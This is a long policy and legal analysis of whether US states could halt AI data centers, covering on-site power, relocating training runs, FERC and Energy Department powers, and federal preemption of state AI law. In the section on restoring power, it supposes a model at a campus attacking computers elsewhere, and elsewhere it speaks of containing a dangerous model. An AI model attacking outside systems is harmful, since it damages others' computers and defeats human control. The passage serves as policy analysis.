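A state with clear legal authority to halt a data center might still not slow AI development much, because the owner could keep the computers running on its own power plants or the developer could move the work to another state. In 2026 few campuses can run without the grid, though many more plan to. A large training run is usually hard to move, although some other kinds of computing move easily.

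### How much power the largest campuses generate

Developers build their own power plants mainly because a grid connection takes too long. The wait can reach seven years in the busiest part of Virginia, according to *Bypassing the Grid* by Thomas, who runs Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. Thomas found 59 US data centers planning about 90 GW of on-site generation as of mid-2026. About 2 GW of that was running, nearly all at xAI's two Colossus sites and at Abilene.

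| Campus | On-site generation running in mid-2026 | Share of the campus's needs |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 and 2 (Tennessee) | 1,498 MW | Most |
| Stargate Abilene (Texas) | 360 MW | About a third |
| Prometheus (Ohio) | None, but 400 MW due by September | Under half, once running |
| New Carlisle (Indiana), Fairwater Atlanta (Georgia) | None known, apart from backup | – |

The shares are rough because they compare Thomas's generator figures with Epoch AI's later estimates of each campus's size. On these numbers, a grid cutoff would have slowed Abilene and stopped New Carlisle once its backup power ran out, but Colossus could have kept most of its computers running.

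A gas plant can run for as long as its pipeline delivers fuel, but batteries and diesel generators can power a campus for much less time. The batteries planned for Meta's campus at Bowling Green, Ohio, would store 678 megawatt-hours and deliver up to 339 MW, enough for two hours at full output. Data centers commonly keep a day or two of diesel on site and order more during an outage. A 1 GW campus would need roughly 200 tanker trucks of diesel a day, so diesel could get it through a grid emergency but hardly through a 90-day halt.

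On-site generation is growing quickly. Thomas (2026) reports in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW of Their Own* that by October plans exceeded 100 GW and operating capacity had nearly doubled since June. Anthropic had become one of the largest buyers. Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect on-site plants to power well over half of new US data centers from 2028. However, many of the planned plants may never be built. In mid-2026, 60 percent of the planned capacity had no permits, and Thomas thought operating capacity could be anywhere from 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027.

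State action on the grid is one cause of this growth. Thomas writes that AEP Ohio's 28-month pause convinced developers that a connection there would take a long time, and that Texas's Senate Bill 6 may also have encouraged on-site plants. If a state uses its control over the grid to stop data centers, developers may respond by building ones that don't need the grid.

### State powers over a site off the grid

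A campus that generates its own power avoids the utility's control but is still subject to the state's, because its power plant needs fuel, an air permit and, in some states, a siting approval. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline planned for OpenAI and Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, which is to have a 2.45 GW plant. The developers had switched from turbines to fuel cells, which pollute less but still need gas, and Thomas expects the campus to miss its 2027 opening date. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW plant. Its $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft requires it to deliver nine batches of computing capacity, seven of which depend on that plant.

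Other states have made on-site plants easier to build. In 2025, Ohio created a 45-day approval process that includes no public notice or hearing. In Wyoming, some developers avoid an 18-month siting review by building in existing industrial parks.

Utility monopoly laws give some states another way to stop an on-site power plant. American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* says that it is illegal for AI companies to supply their own power in a majority of states. That is probably too broad, because many states allow a company to own a plant and use all the output itself. The monopoly laws matter more when a separate company owns the plant and sells power to the data center. A utility commission in a monopoly state could forbid that arrangement before the plant opened.

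All of these powers work best before the plant starts running. To stop a running plant, a state would need to find an air permit violation or use an emergency law that also covers gas burned on site, as New Jersey's energy emergency statute does.

A grid cutoff might affect even a site with plenty of generators. Depp (2026) points out in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* that such a site may still rely on the grid for balancing and backup. Gas engines can't keep up with the swings in a training run's power demand. Colossus uses large batteries to absorb these swings, but a site without batteries might have to slow its computers or shut down.

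### Which work can move

Running finished models is the easiest work to move, because a developer can send users' requests to any campus that has a copy of the model and idle chips. Small experiments are also easy to restart elsewhere.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Developers can move the attempts to another site almost as easily. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a system that makes the attempts in one data center and updates the model in another. The chips making the attempts need a new copy of the model after each update. In a test, the first group of chips waited 2.5 seconds for its copy to arrive from the other data center, and the rest then fetched it locally in under half a second. If a state halted the campus making the attempts, the developer could move that work to a third site.

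A single large pretraining run is much harder to move. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data.) *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a cluster that spans several neighboring buildings on one very fast network. Each building holds one or more complete working copies of the model. The chips that share a copy exchange data constantly, so they stay in the same building, but slower links are enough between copies in different buildings. Sending the saved model to another site is easy, but to continue the run there, the developer also needs a cluster of similar chips with the same kind of network.

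Each of these moves also requires spare chips. If the developer's other campuses are full, the relocated work displaces other work.

#### Training across several sites

A developer that already trains across several sites has less to fear from one state. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Nvidia has tested the training of a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart, Epoch AI reports. (Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns.)

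Epoch AI also sketched a plan to spread a 10 GW training run over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would process different data and combine their results about every five seconds. Combining would take less than a quarter of a second, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The fiber network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. But the developer would have to get permits in many states and lay 4,800 km of fiber before the run began, which it couldn't do in response to a 90-day halt.

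Newer methods need much less fiber. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links about as fast as existing links between data centers. Each group of chips works mostly alone and occasionally shares its results. When the researchers deliberately disabled whole groups, the others kept training, and the disabled groups rejoined later. If a state cut off one of four sites in such a run, training would probably slow down but continue.

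It isn't clear how well cross-site training works for frontier models, which are far larger. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), a small model trained across three supercomputers scored 34.7 on a measure of prediction error, compared with 28.2 for the same model trained in one place. The paper calls the value of cross-site training today "operational rather than competitive." The DeepMind model, by contrast, performed about as well as one trained conventionally. A large developer with its own network could probably do the same at a larger scale, but most large developers still prefer to build big campuses.

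### An illustrative 90-day halt

Suppose a developer has 5 GW of data centers, all fully used, including a 1.2 GW campus in one state. If the state halts that campus for 90 days, the developer loses 24 percent of its computing (1.2 ÷ 5) for that time, or about 22 days of its entire fleet's work (0.24 × 90).

That is the maximum loss, assuming each megawatt supports the same amount of computing. If on-site plants kept 400 MW of the campus running, the loss would fall to 16 percent, or about 14 days.

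The delay to a particular model could be much longer. Suppose the halted campus holds the developer's main training cluster, the run there has 60 days left, and moving it to another cluster takes 14 days.

| Where the run continues | How late the model is |
|---|---|
| Nowhere until the halt ends | 90 days |
| On a cluster half as fast, then back on the original | 52 days |
| On an equally fast cluster in another state | 14 days |

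In the middle case, the slower cluster has 76 days before the halt ends and does 38 days' worth of work. The original cluster then does the remaining 22 days' worth. The developer loses the same 22 days of computing in all three cases, because a run that moves displaces other work. A state that wanted to delay a specific model would therefore need to know where the developer was training it and whether another cluster could take over.

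### What a six-week delay is worth

Delaying one model sets AI progress back by less than the length of the delay. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The group assumed that research and development continue during the delay, and it thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

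The assumption about research probably explains much of the result. Researchers can spend the six weeks improving their methods, and the postponed run can then use those improvements.

Amodei takes a different view. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views could be right. A six-week delay might make one company lose its lead without much changing when the first company reaches a dangerous capability. A state halt that affected one developer could have the same result, since its rivals elsewhere would keep working.

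The 2-to-3-day figure doesn't apply directly to a state halt. Anthropic kept its chips and could use them for other research, whereas a company whose campus is shut down can't use the chips there at all. A halt could therefore slow research more than a voluntary delay of the same length, but only at campuses in that state.

Lifland reports a much larger effect from a different measure, requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland's group estimates that this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. Utility commissions and permitting agencies have no obvious power to impose it.

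These estimates matter less if the state is trying to contain one dangerous model. In that case even a few days could be valuable, provided the developer doesn't restart the model elsewhere.

### Whether construction simply moves

Critics of the 2026 pauses argue that a single state can't reduce total construction. Depp writes that demand for computing persists after a state blocks a data center, so the facility "simply goes elsewhere," and the state loses the investment and tax base. NetChoice, a technology industry group, predicted in its statement *New York Chooses Stagnation Over Smart Data Center Policy* that New York's order would send projects to competing states.

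There is little direct evidence yet that the pauses lead developers to move projects to other states. The pauses are only a few months old, and clear cases are hard to find. OpenAI gave up a planned 900 MW expansion at Abilene and directed that capacity to other locations, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). But it did so months before the Texas pause, and Microsoft then took a 900 MW site next door. Huff (2026) reported in *Texas data center project pulled after facing community backlash* that the developer Diode Ventures canceled a project in East Texas in July because of Governor Abbott's tougher stance on rural data centers. That was also before the pause, and Diode did not move the project elsewhere.

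The critics' argument is stronger for projects still in early planning. Once a developer has a site, a grid study and some permits, it has to start again if it moves. Epoch AI found in 2025 that grid connection requests above 200 MW took more than 55 months to process. An on-site plant can be much faster. xAI had its first chips at Colossus running about four months after starting work on the site. But the equipment is scarce. Crusoe, which builds the Abilene campus, had bought every turbine it could get and ordered 29 more from Boom Supersonic, a company developing passenger jets.

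Several states acting together would leave developers fewer places to go. After the November 2026 elections, Stock and Thornton (2026) reported in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting* that states interested in a pause have about two-fifths of the country's planned capacity. Those states may not adopt one, and the other 60 percent of capacity would remain open if they did. In the illustration above, if other states with 1.8 GW of the developer's campuses joined the halt, the developer would lose 60 percent of its computing, or 54 days of its fleet's work. The main training run might still fit in the remaining 2 GW, but it would displace more than half of the work already running there.

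A halt in one state whose sites are hard to replace might achieve more than halts in several states whose sites are not. Five states account for 83 percent of the on-site generation that Thomas found in developers' plans, and Texas leads by a wide margin because it has cheap gas, pipelines and permissive rules. A developer planning a 5 GW campus would find it hard to avoid a Texas halt that covered on-site plants. A developer willing to train across many smaller sites could avoid it more easily, since Epoch AI identified 23 places in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 MW of spare generating capacity nearby.

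The states with the best sites would lose the most from a pause, and any state that doesn't join can attract the investment that the others turn away. Wyoming has no corporate income tax, and its governor has said the state wants to "innovate rather than regulate." Crusoe has approval for a campus there of up to 10 GW.

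## Federal electricity law

A state's halt on data centers must comply with valid federal law, which the Constitution makes supreme over state law. The most important statute for a data center's power supply is the Federal Power Act of 1935, which divides control of electricity between the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the states. That division mostly favors a state that wants to stop supplying power to a data center. However, the Trump administration has since October 2025 pressed FERC to take a larger role, and the Energy Secretary has an emergency power that could counter some state orders within hours.

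### Express, field and conflict preemption

Federal law can displace, or preempt, state law in three ways. In express preemption, a federal statute explicitly bars states from regulating something, as one did for airline fares and routes in 1978. In field preemption, Congress reserves a whole subject for federal regulation, so states can't regulate it even with rules that agree with the federal ones. Conflict preemption applies when it is impossible to obey both the state and the federal rule, or when the state rule obstructs Congress's goals.

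Many disputes under the Federal Power Act concern field preemption, because FERC alone regulates wholesale rates and interstate transmission. A direct conflict is more likely in an emergency, when a federal official might order a power plant to run after a state official has ordered it to stop.

### Wholesale and retail sales

The Federal Power Act gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) authority over transmission and wholesale sales in interstate commerce. Wholesale sales are sales to buyers, such as utilities, that resell the electricity. The Act leaves states authority over "any other sale," including retail sales to data centers, and over local distribution lines and the siting of power plants.

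Actions on one side of this line constantly affect the other. If a state ordered a utility to stop serving a 1 GW campus, the utility would buy less power, and wholesale prices across the region might fall. That effect probably wouldn't bring the order within FERC's jurisdiction, because the order would target a retail sale, and the Supreme Court considered what a state law targets in *ONEOK v. Learjet*, a 2015 case about natural gas. In *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), the Court described the matching limit on FERC, which may regulate practices that directly affect wholesale rates but can't regulate a retail sale, however much that sale affects the wholesale market.

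In *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing*, also decided in 2016, the Court held that Maryland had intruded on FERC's authority. The state feared a power shortage and wanted a developer to build a new gas plant, so it made its utilities sign a 20-year contract with the developer. The plant would sell its capacity in PJM's auction, under rules that FERC had approved. The utilities would pay the developer the difference if the auction price was below the contract price, and the developer would pay them the difference if it was above. The developer would therefore receive the contract price regardless of the auction price.

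The Court unanimously struck down the program because Maryland had replaced a wholesale price that FERC had approved with one of its own. The narrow ruling left states free to encourage new plants in other ways, including tax breaks and direct subsidies, as long as the payment didn't depend on the plant's sales in the wholesale market. Two federal appeals courts relied on that limit in 2018 when they upheld subsidies for nuclear plants in New York and Illinois.

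A state would repeat Maryland's mistake if it tried to stop AI data centers by controlling wholesale supply, for instance by capping what power plants could charge the data centers' utilities. Regulating the utilities' retail service to data centers would be much safer legally.

#### Why Texas is different

FERC's ordinary authority covers only interstate commerce. Texas utilities long avoided building lines into other states, and the few links that now connect most of Texas to neighboring grids operate under special terms that keep that part of the state outside this authority. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), which concerned PJM, gives wholesale sales inside ERCOT as an example of sales that the Act leaves to a state.

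Texas can therefore regulate both sides of its market. When its commission required Crusoe's data centers to leave the grid within 30 minutes, it didn't have to consider whether that condition intruded on interstate rates. FERC still approves mandatory reliability standards that cover ERCOT, and the Energy Secretary can still issue emergency orders to it.

### The Energy Secretary's proposal for large loads

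FERC had historically left the connection of data centers and other large customers to states and utilities. On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent it a proposal to change that. A 1977 law lets the secretary propose rules to FERC, but FERC decides whether to adopt them. According to FERC, Wright proposed rules for customers needing more than 20 MW and asked whether those willing to reduce their electricity use should get grid studies within 60 days.

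Wright's department argued that connecting a large customer directly to the interstate transmission system is part of transmission service, so FERC already had authority over it. The department said states would keep control of retail sales and power plant siting. State regulators objected to the expansion, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. The record grew to more than 3,500 pages of comments from nearly 175 parties.

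The outcome mattered a great deal for state halts. AEP Ohio kept new data centers waiting for 28 months under state oversight. If FERC had controlled the terms of connection, the utility would probably have had to justify that pause to FERC, and a state commission would have had a much weaker claim to impose one.

#### Data centers beside power plants

On December 18, 2025, FERC first ruled on the narrower question of how PJM should treat data centers that share a site with a power plant. Several parties argued that state commissions should regulate parts of these arrangements. FERC disagreed and claimed exclusive authority over power plants' connections to the interstate grid, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*.

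FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings* (2025) directed PJM to require one of three transmission services for each of these data centers: ordinary network service, service that guarantees grid power up to a fixed amount, or service that also has a fixed limit but that PJM can interrupt. The utility or other supplier serving the data center chooses the service.

States kept "exclusive authority" over retail terms and power plant siting, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. So a state that gives its utilities a monopoly can still forbid a power plant to sell directly to the data center next door. But a state in PJM's region couldn't simply copy the Crusoe order, because FERC would control the power plant's connection and the transmission service. The state's commission could put a shutdown condition on the data center's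 retail service.

### The June 2026 orders

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered each of the six grid operators it regulates to defend its rules for large loads or propose new ones. These operators run the grids of California, New England, New York, and much of the Midwest, the Great Plains and the mid-Atlantic. FERC did not assert the authority Wright had proposed.

The orders cover new customers of 50 MW or more that connect to high-voltage lines. FERC wanted grid studies for these customers finished within 60 to 90 days. It also wanted the customers to disclose similar requests elsewhere and provide financial security for grid upgrades.

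A utility that wants to supply a data center usually needs transmission service from the grid operator. A study determines which new lines that service requires, and the cost of those lines goes into transmission rates, which FERC regulates. FERC therefore claimed exclusive authority over how the grid operator or transmission owner studies the utility's request. It claimed no new authority over the connection of large loads.

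The commissioners also said that states would continue to regulate retail terms, which companies may sell power to a data center, and "any siting decisions and construction associated with the large load project." The last item covers both the data center and any power plant built for it. This strongly supports a permit pause like New York's, since FERC has disclaimed control over the decisions that the pause affects.

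Utilities would be less able to delay a project by leaving its study unfinished. A 90-day study could still find that the grid needs a line that will take five years to build, so a real transmission shortage would hold up a data center as before. But a state commission that ordered utilities to stop studying AI data centers would be acting where FERC claims exclusive authority.

FERC also directed transmission owners to consider requiring large customers to pay for equipment that lets the owners disconnect them remotely. If the final rules include this requirement, utilities in all six regions could have a switch like the one Texas requires. The rules would apply mainly to new connections, because FERC said it did not intend to disrupt existing commercial arrangements.

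The orders do not cover Georgia or other states without an independent grid operator. FERC left Wright's original proposal open for possible action in those regions. Some commissioners may want to go further. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if grid operators did not fix the problems, as Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*.

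### FERC's rejection of PJM's curtailment plan

On October 9, FERC gave states stronger support by rejecting most of PJM's August plan to cut power to new data centers first in a shortage. The commissioners wrote that the Federal Power Act leaves retail sales "to the states alone," according to a news report excerpted in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

PJM's difficulty was that most data centers are retail customers. *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (2026), by the investment newsletter writer Michael Gayed, quotes FERC's objection that parts of the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed." FERC accepted only PJM's 50 MW definition of a large load and a registry of such customers, and PJM may try again.

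The ruling undoes part of Governor Shapiro's plan for Pennsylvania, which relied on PJM's new rules. But it supports his request that the state commission make utilities cut power to data centers first, since FERC said that states decide which retail customers lose power. Pennsylvania would still need authority under its own law to order this. FERC also thought PJM's plan might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*), and data centers could make a similar complaint to the state commission.

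In a separate case, PJM's independent market monitor asked FERC to establish that PJM could reject large loads it couldn't serve reliably. RTO Insider, a trade publication, reported that FERC denied the complaint, noting that the issues were already under consideration in other proceedings. A state therefore can't count on PJM to turn away a data center.

#### The November filings

The six grid operators sent FERC new rules between November 13 and 19 (Gayed, 2026, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*). PJM proposed to study large loads and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That is about four times as long as FERC wanted for large loads alone, so PJM may have to defend the difference. FERC normally has 60 days to act on such filings, so its first decisions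 should come around January 2027.

### Emergency orders under section 202(c)

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the Energy Secretary emergency powers that FERC lacks in ordinary times. The secretary may order the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" to deal with a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of power or fuel, or "other causes." The secretary doesn't have to give notice or hold a hearing first.

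A 202(c) order that might conflict with environmental law expires after 90 days, but the energy secretary can renew it. In May 2025 the Energy Department ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open past its planned closing date, and renewed that order at least three times. A company is not liable for breaking a federal, state or local environmental rule if complying with a 202(c) order required it to do so.

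In 2026 the department began using section 202(c) to draw on data centers' backup generators. It issued orders of this kind in late January, including one to ERCOT during a winter storm. In May it issued another to PJM, whose terms Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026) describes:

| Term | May 2026 order to PJM |
|---|---|
| Dates | May 18 to 20 |
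| Reasons | Unusually hot weather, an abrupt rise in demand and a shortage of power |
| What PJM could do | Direct data centers and other large customers to run backup generators |
| When | As a last resort, before or during the alert level at which PJM cuts firm customers |
| Condition for customers | Follow environmental requirements as far as feasible |

Gibson Dunn expects the department to use this power more often, though such orders leave the computers running.

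### Restoring power that a state has cut

A governor might order a utility to cut power to a running AI campus because a model there has attacked computers elsewhere. No court appears to have decided whether section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act would let the Energy Secretary order the campus reconnected.

The secretary's best argument is that section 202(c) authorizes orders for the "delivery" of electricity and doesn't limit them to wholesale customers. FERC's October ruling wouldn't settle the question, because it concerned PJM's rules rather than the secretary's emergency power. The department has already used the section to put retail customers' own generators into service.

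The state would answer that there is no electrical emergency, because cutting off a large campus leaves the grid with more power for everyone else. A court could read "other causes" to mean other causes of a power shortage, in which case one customer's loss of service wouldn't qualify. The state seems to have the better argument under ordinary conditions, though judges might hesitate to overrule the secretary on a question of national emergency.

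The secretary might instead rely on a clause that applies during "any war in which the United States is engaged." The government could cite xAI's statement in court about the military's use of Grok to argue that the model's data center needs power for the war. It isn't clear whether the clause covers a conflict in which Congress hasn't declared war.

#### A state order against a power plant

The secretary would have a stronger case if the state had halted a campus by shutting its power plant. Under the department's regulations, an emergency can result from "a regulatory action which prohibits the use of certain electric power supply facilities." The supply of electricity would still have to be inadequate, but the secretary could argue that without its plant, the campus would draw hundreds of megawatts from a grid that couldn't spare them.

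In 2005, a coal plant in Alexandria, Virginia, shut down after the state's environmental regulator demanded action on its air pollution. The plant helped supply central Washington, and losing it left the area dependent on a few transmission lines. That December, the Energy Department ordered the plant to run again under set conditions. The order addressed the risk of a blackout in the capital, so it is a weaker precedent for an order meant only to keep a private company's computers running.

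Section 202(c) could still be a serious obstacle to a halt based on air permits. If Mississippi ordered xAI to stop its turbines, a valid federal order could require the company to keep them running and protect it from liability under the state's air rules.

#### Speed and limits

A 202(c) order could take effect the day the secretary signed it. A state challenging it would normally have to ask the department to reconsider before going to a federal appeals court, and the department could take 30 days to respond. The order would remain in force during that time unless the department or a court suspended it. Even an unlawful order could therefore defeat a state halt meant to last only a few days.

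However, an order under section 202(c) could require a utility to deliver power to a campus, but it wouldn't require anyone to run the computers. If the governor had validly commandeered the campus under a state disaster law, restoring the power wouldn't by itself restore the owner's control. A governor who expected federal opposition would therefore do better to issue a separate order against the training run than to rely only on the utility to cut the power.

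### The safest and most exposed state actions

The table ranks possible state actions by their legal risk under federal electricity law, from lowest to highest. The ranking assumes that state law authorizes each action, and it does not account for other federal laws or constitutional claims.

| State action | Position | Main federal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing permits to build data centers | Safest | Little, since FERC leaves siting and construction to states |
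| Setting retail deposits, minimum bills or conditions of service | Safe | A term that changes a wholesale price or transmission charge |
| Ordering utilities to cut data centers first in a shortage | Fairly safe | A 202(c) order |
| Cutting off one campus when the grid has enough power | Less certain | A 202(c) order to restore service |
| Shutting a power plant that supplies a campus | Exposed in an emergency | A 202(c) order to keep generating |
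| Ordering utilities to stop grid studies for data centers | Exposed outside ERCOT | FERC's claim to exclusive authority over studies |
| Setting wholesale prices or restricting wholesale sales | Most exposed outside ERCOT | Field preemption, as in *Hughes* |

A permit pause is the safest action, but it can't stop a training run in progress. A state can do that by cutting the data center's power, though the Energy Secretary might order it restored.

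## Federal AI policy and the preemption of state law

As of early December 2026, no federal statute barred states from regulating AI development. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), for example, imposes duties on companies that build the most advanced models. President Donald Trump wants Congress to replace such laws with a national standard, and members of both parties have drafted bills that would do so. Most of the proposals with known terms target state laws about AI models and would probably not affect permits or utility rules. If one of these proposals passed, a state might still be able to halt a data center over its electricity or water use, but not over the danger of a model.

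### The December 2025 executive order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order sets a policy of maintaining US dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Trump used it to press states through lawsuits, federal money and a request for legislation.

The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal AI policy. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

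The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States with listed laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband program, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law could keep a grant by agreeing not to enforce it during the grant period.

Finally, two White House advisers had to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws. Section 8 exempts some state laws from that draft, including otherwise lawful ones on "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms." The last phrase probably means that the advisers could still propose permitting reforms covering all kinds of projects. A federal law that gave every state agency a firm deadline for deciding environmental permits would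 fit that description, and it could cut short a pause like New York's.

The protection for data center laws also applies only to the advisers' draft, not to the task force or the funding conditions. The order doesn't define "State AI law," so the attorney general could try to treat a data center pause as one.

#### Why the order can't displace state law

An executive order is an instruction to the federal government, not a statute. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, explains that Congress could preempt some state AI laws but that a president generally can't do so alone. A developer therefore can't defeat a state's pause on its project by citing Trump's order.

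Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, but only within the authority Congress has given them. Trump told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt state rules. The commission's authority covers communications such as broadcasting and telephone service, so a state would have a strong argument that the commission can't regulate AI training.

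#### Federal lawsuits since the order

The Justice Department's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the new policy appears to have been in Colorado, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. xAI sued in April 2026 over a state law against "algorithmic discrimination," and the department asked to join the suit two weeks later. The department argued that the law denied people equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex while permitting some discrimination meant to promote diversity.

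According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the Justice Department's announcement didn't mention the task force, and the Commerce Department had still not released its list, which was due on March 11. Colorado had already repealed its law by July, when *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described another federal proposal that singled it out.

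Data center pauses have drawn criticism from Washington, but the federal government has apparently not sued over them. The day after Governor Hochul signed New York's order, Trump called it a "terrible decision" and demanded that she reverse it (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’*). She refused within hours. The law firm Thompson Hine expected legal challenges to the order over developers' property rights, contracts and pending applications, and over the limits of the governor's authority. Developers have already sued cities and counties in federal court, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*.

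The federal government would have trouble finding grounds to sue New York. FERC has said that states control the siting and construction of data centers, and Congress has passed no AI law that the pause could violate. The task force would probably have to rely on the Constitution's protection of interstate commerce.

### Proposals in Congress

In 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems," with a few exceptions. LawAI finds this provision far broader than the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank.

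Supporters then looked for another bill to carry the preemption language, Quinlan (2025) reported that November in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They considered the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass, but the version enacted that December left preemption out. A preemption measure generally needs 60 Senate votes, and so some support from both parties, unless it goes through the special process for budget bills.

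In March 2026 the White House sent Congress the legislative framework that the executive order had called for. The framework recommended that Congress keep states from regulating AI development but preserve their generally applicable laws and their zoning authority over AI infrastructure. New York's permit pause and Texas's connection rules would probably survive such a law. A governor's order to stop a training run because the model was dangerous would look much more like regulation of AI development.

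In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft House bill that would preempt some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could not adopt or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The 269-page draft, called the Great American AI Act, would also require audits of leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

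The word "targeting" would help a state defend a pause on every large data center, because those buildings also run finished models, websites and company databases, but it would weaken the defense of a pause limited to campuses used for frontier training. An emergency order against one training run is harder to classify, because its purpose would be to stop the development of a model, but the governor would be using a disaster law that legislators wrote without AI in mind.

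Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, let the federal government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. No text was public when the talks became known in September, so outsiders couldn't tell how the bill would treat permits or utility rules. If federal officials could block a dangerous model, a court might be more willing to conclude that Congress didn't want governors making the same judgment.

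Anthropic circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that the bill would override some state laws, and that Anthropic considered the language on state laws "not precise enough" and planned to rewrite it.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Permit pauses and rules for all large loads | Emergency order against a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework | Recommendation to Congress | Probably survive | Probably falls |
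| Great American AI Act | Draft | Probably survive | Uncertain |
| Senate negotiators' bill | Under negotiation | Unknown | Unknown, but at risk |
| Anthropic's bill | Draft under revision | Unknown | Unknown |

The history of preemption suggests that Congress is more likely to replace state AI safety rules with federal ones than to simply ban them. Congress usually preempts state law on a new technology only when it puts a federal rule in its place, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). One common aim of preemption is to draw on federal expertise, especially in national security. A federal agency responsible for the safety of frontier models would serve that aim, and it would also be the greatest threat to a state halt on data centers based on the dangers of AI.

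### "Generally applicable" laws

Preemption proposals often exempt "generally applicable" state laws. In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) writes that experts agree on very little about what that phrase would mean. They do agree that such a law doesn't single out AI. SB 53 would probably fail that test because it imposes requirements specifically on AI companies.

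Laws that don't mention AI raise harder questions. Tennessee's ELVIS Act bars anyone from using any technology to copy a musician's voice without permission, but legislators plainly passed it because AI had made such copying easy. Other laws were passed for reasons unrelated to AI but burden it more than other technologies. Bullock expects courts to disagree about both kinds.

Texas's connection standards should qualify, because they apply to any site above 75 MW, including a steel mill. A developer could object that the burden falls mostly on data centers, which account for about 90 percent of the demand waiting to connect. The state could reply that the burden is the same for any customer that wants the same amount of power.

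New York's order is somewhat more vulnerable to preemption because it names data centers, though it applies whether they train AI models or store photographs. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, interprets past proposals for a federal moratorium on state AI laws as covering only laws whose "primary purpose" is to regulate AI. New York would have a good case under that test, since its stated concerns are the grid, water and air. A state that denied power only to sites training frontier models would have a poor case, even if it did so through a utility tariff.

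General disaster statutes should also qualify for the exemption, although an order issued under one might not. If a Texas governor commandeered a data center campus to stop an AI model, the developer would argue that the order itself regulated AI. The governor would answer that the legislature gave the same power over a leaking chemical plant. A well-drafted federal bill would state whether the exemption protects only general statutes or also their use against AI in a particular case.

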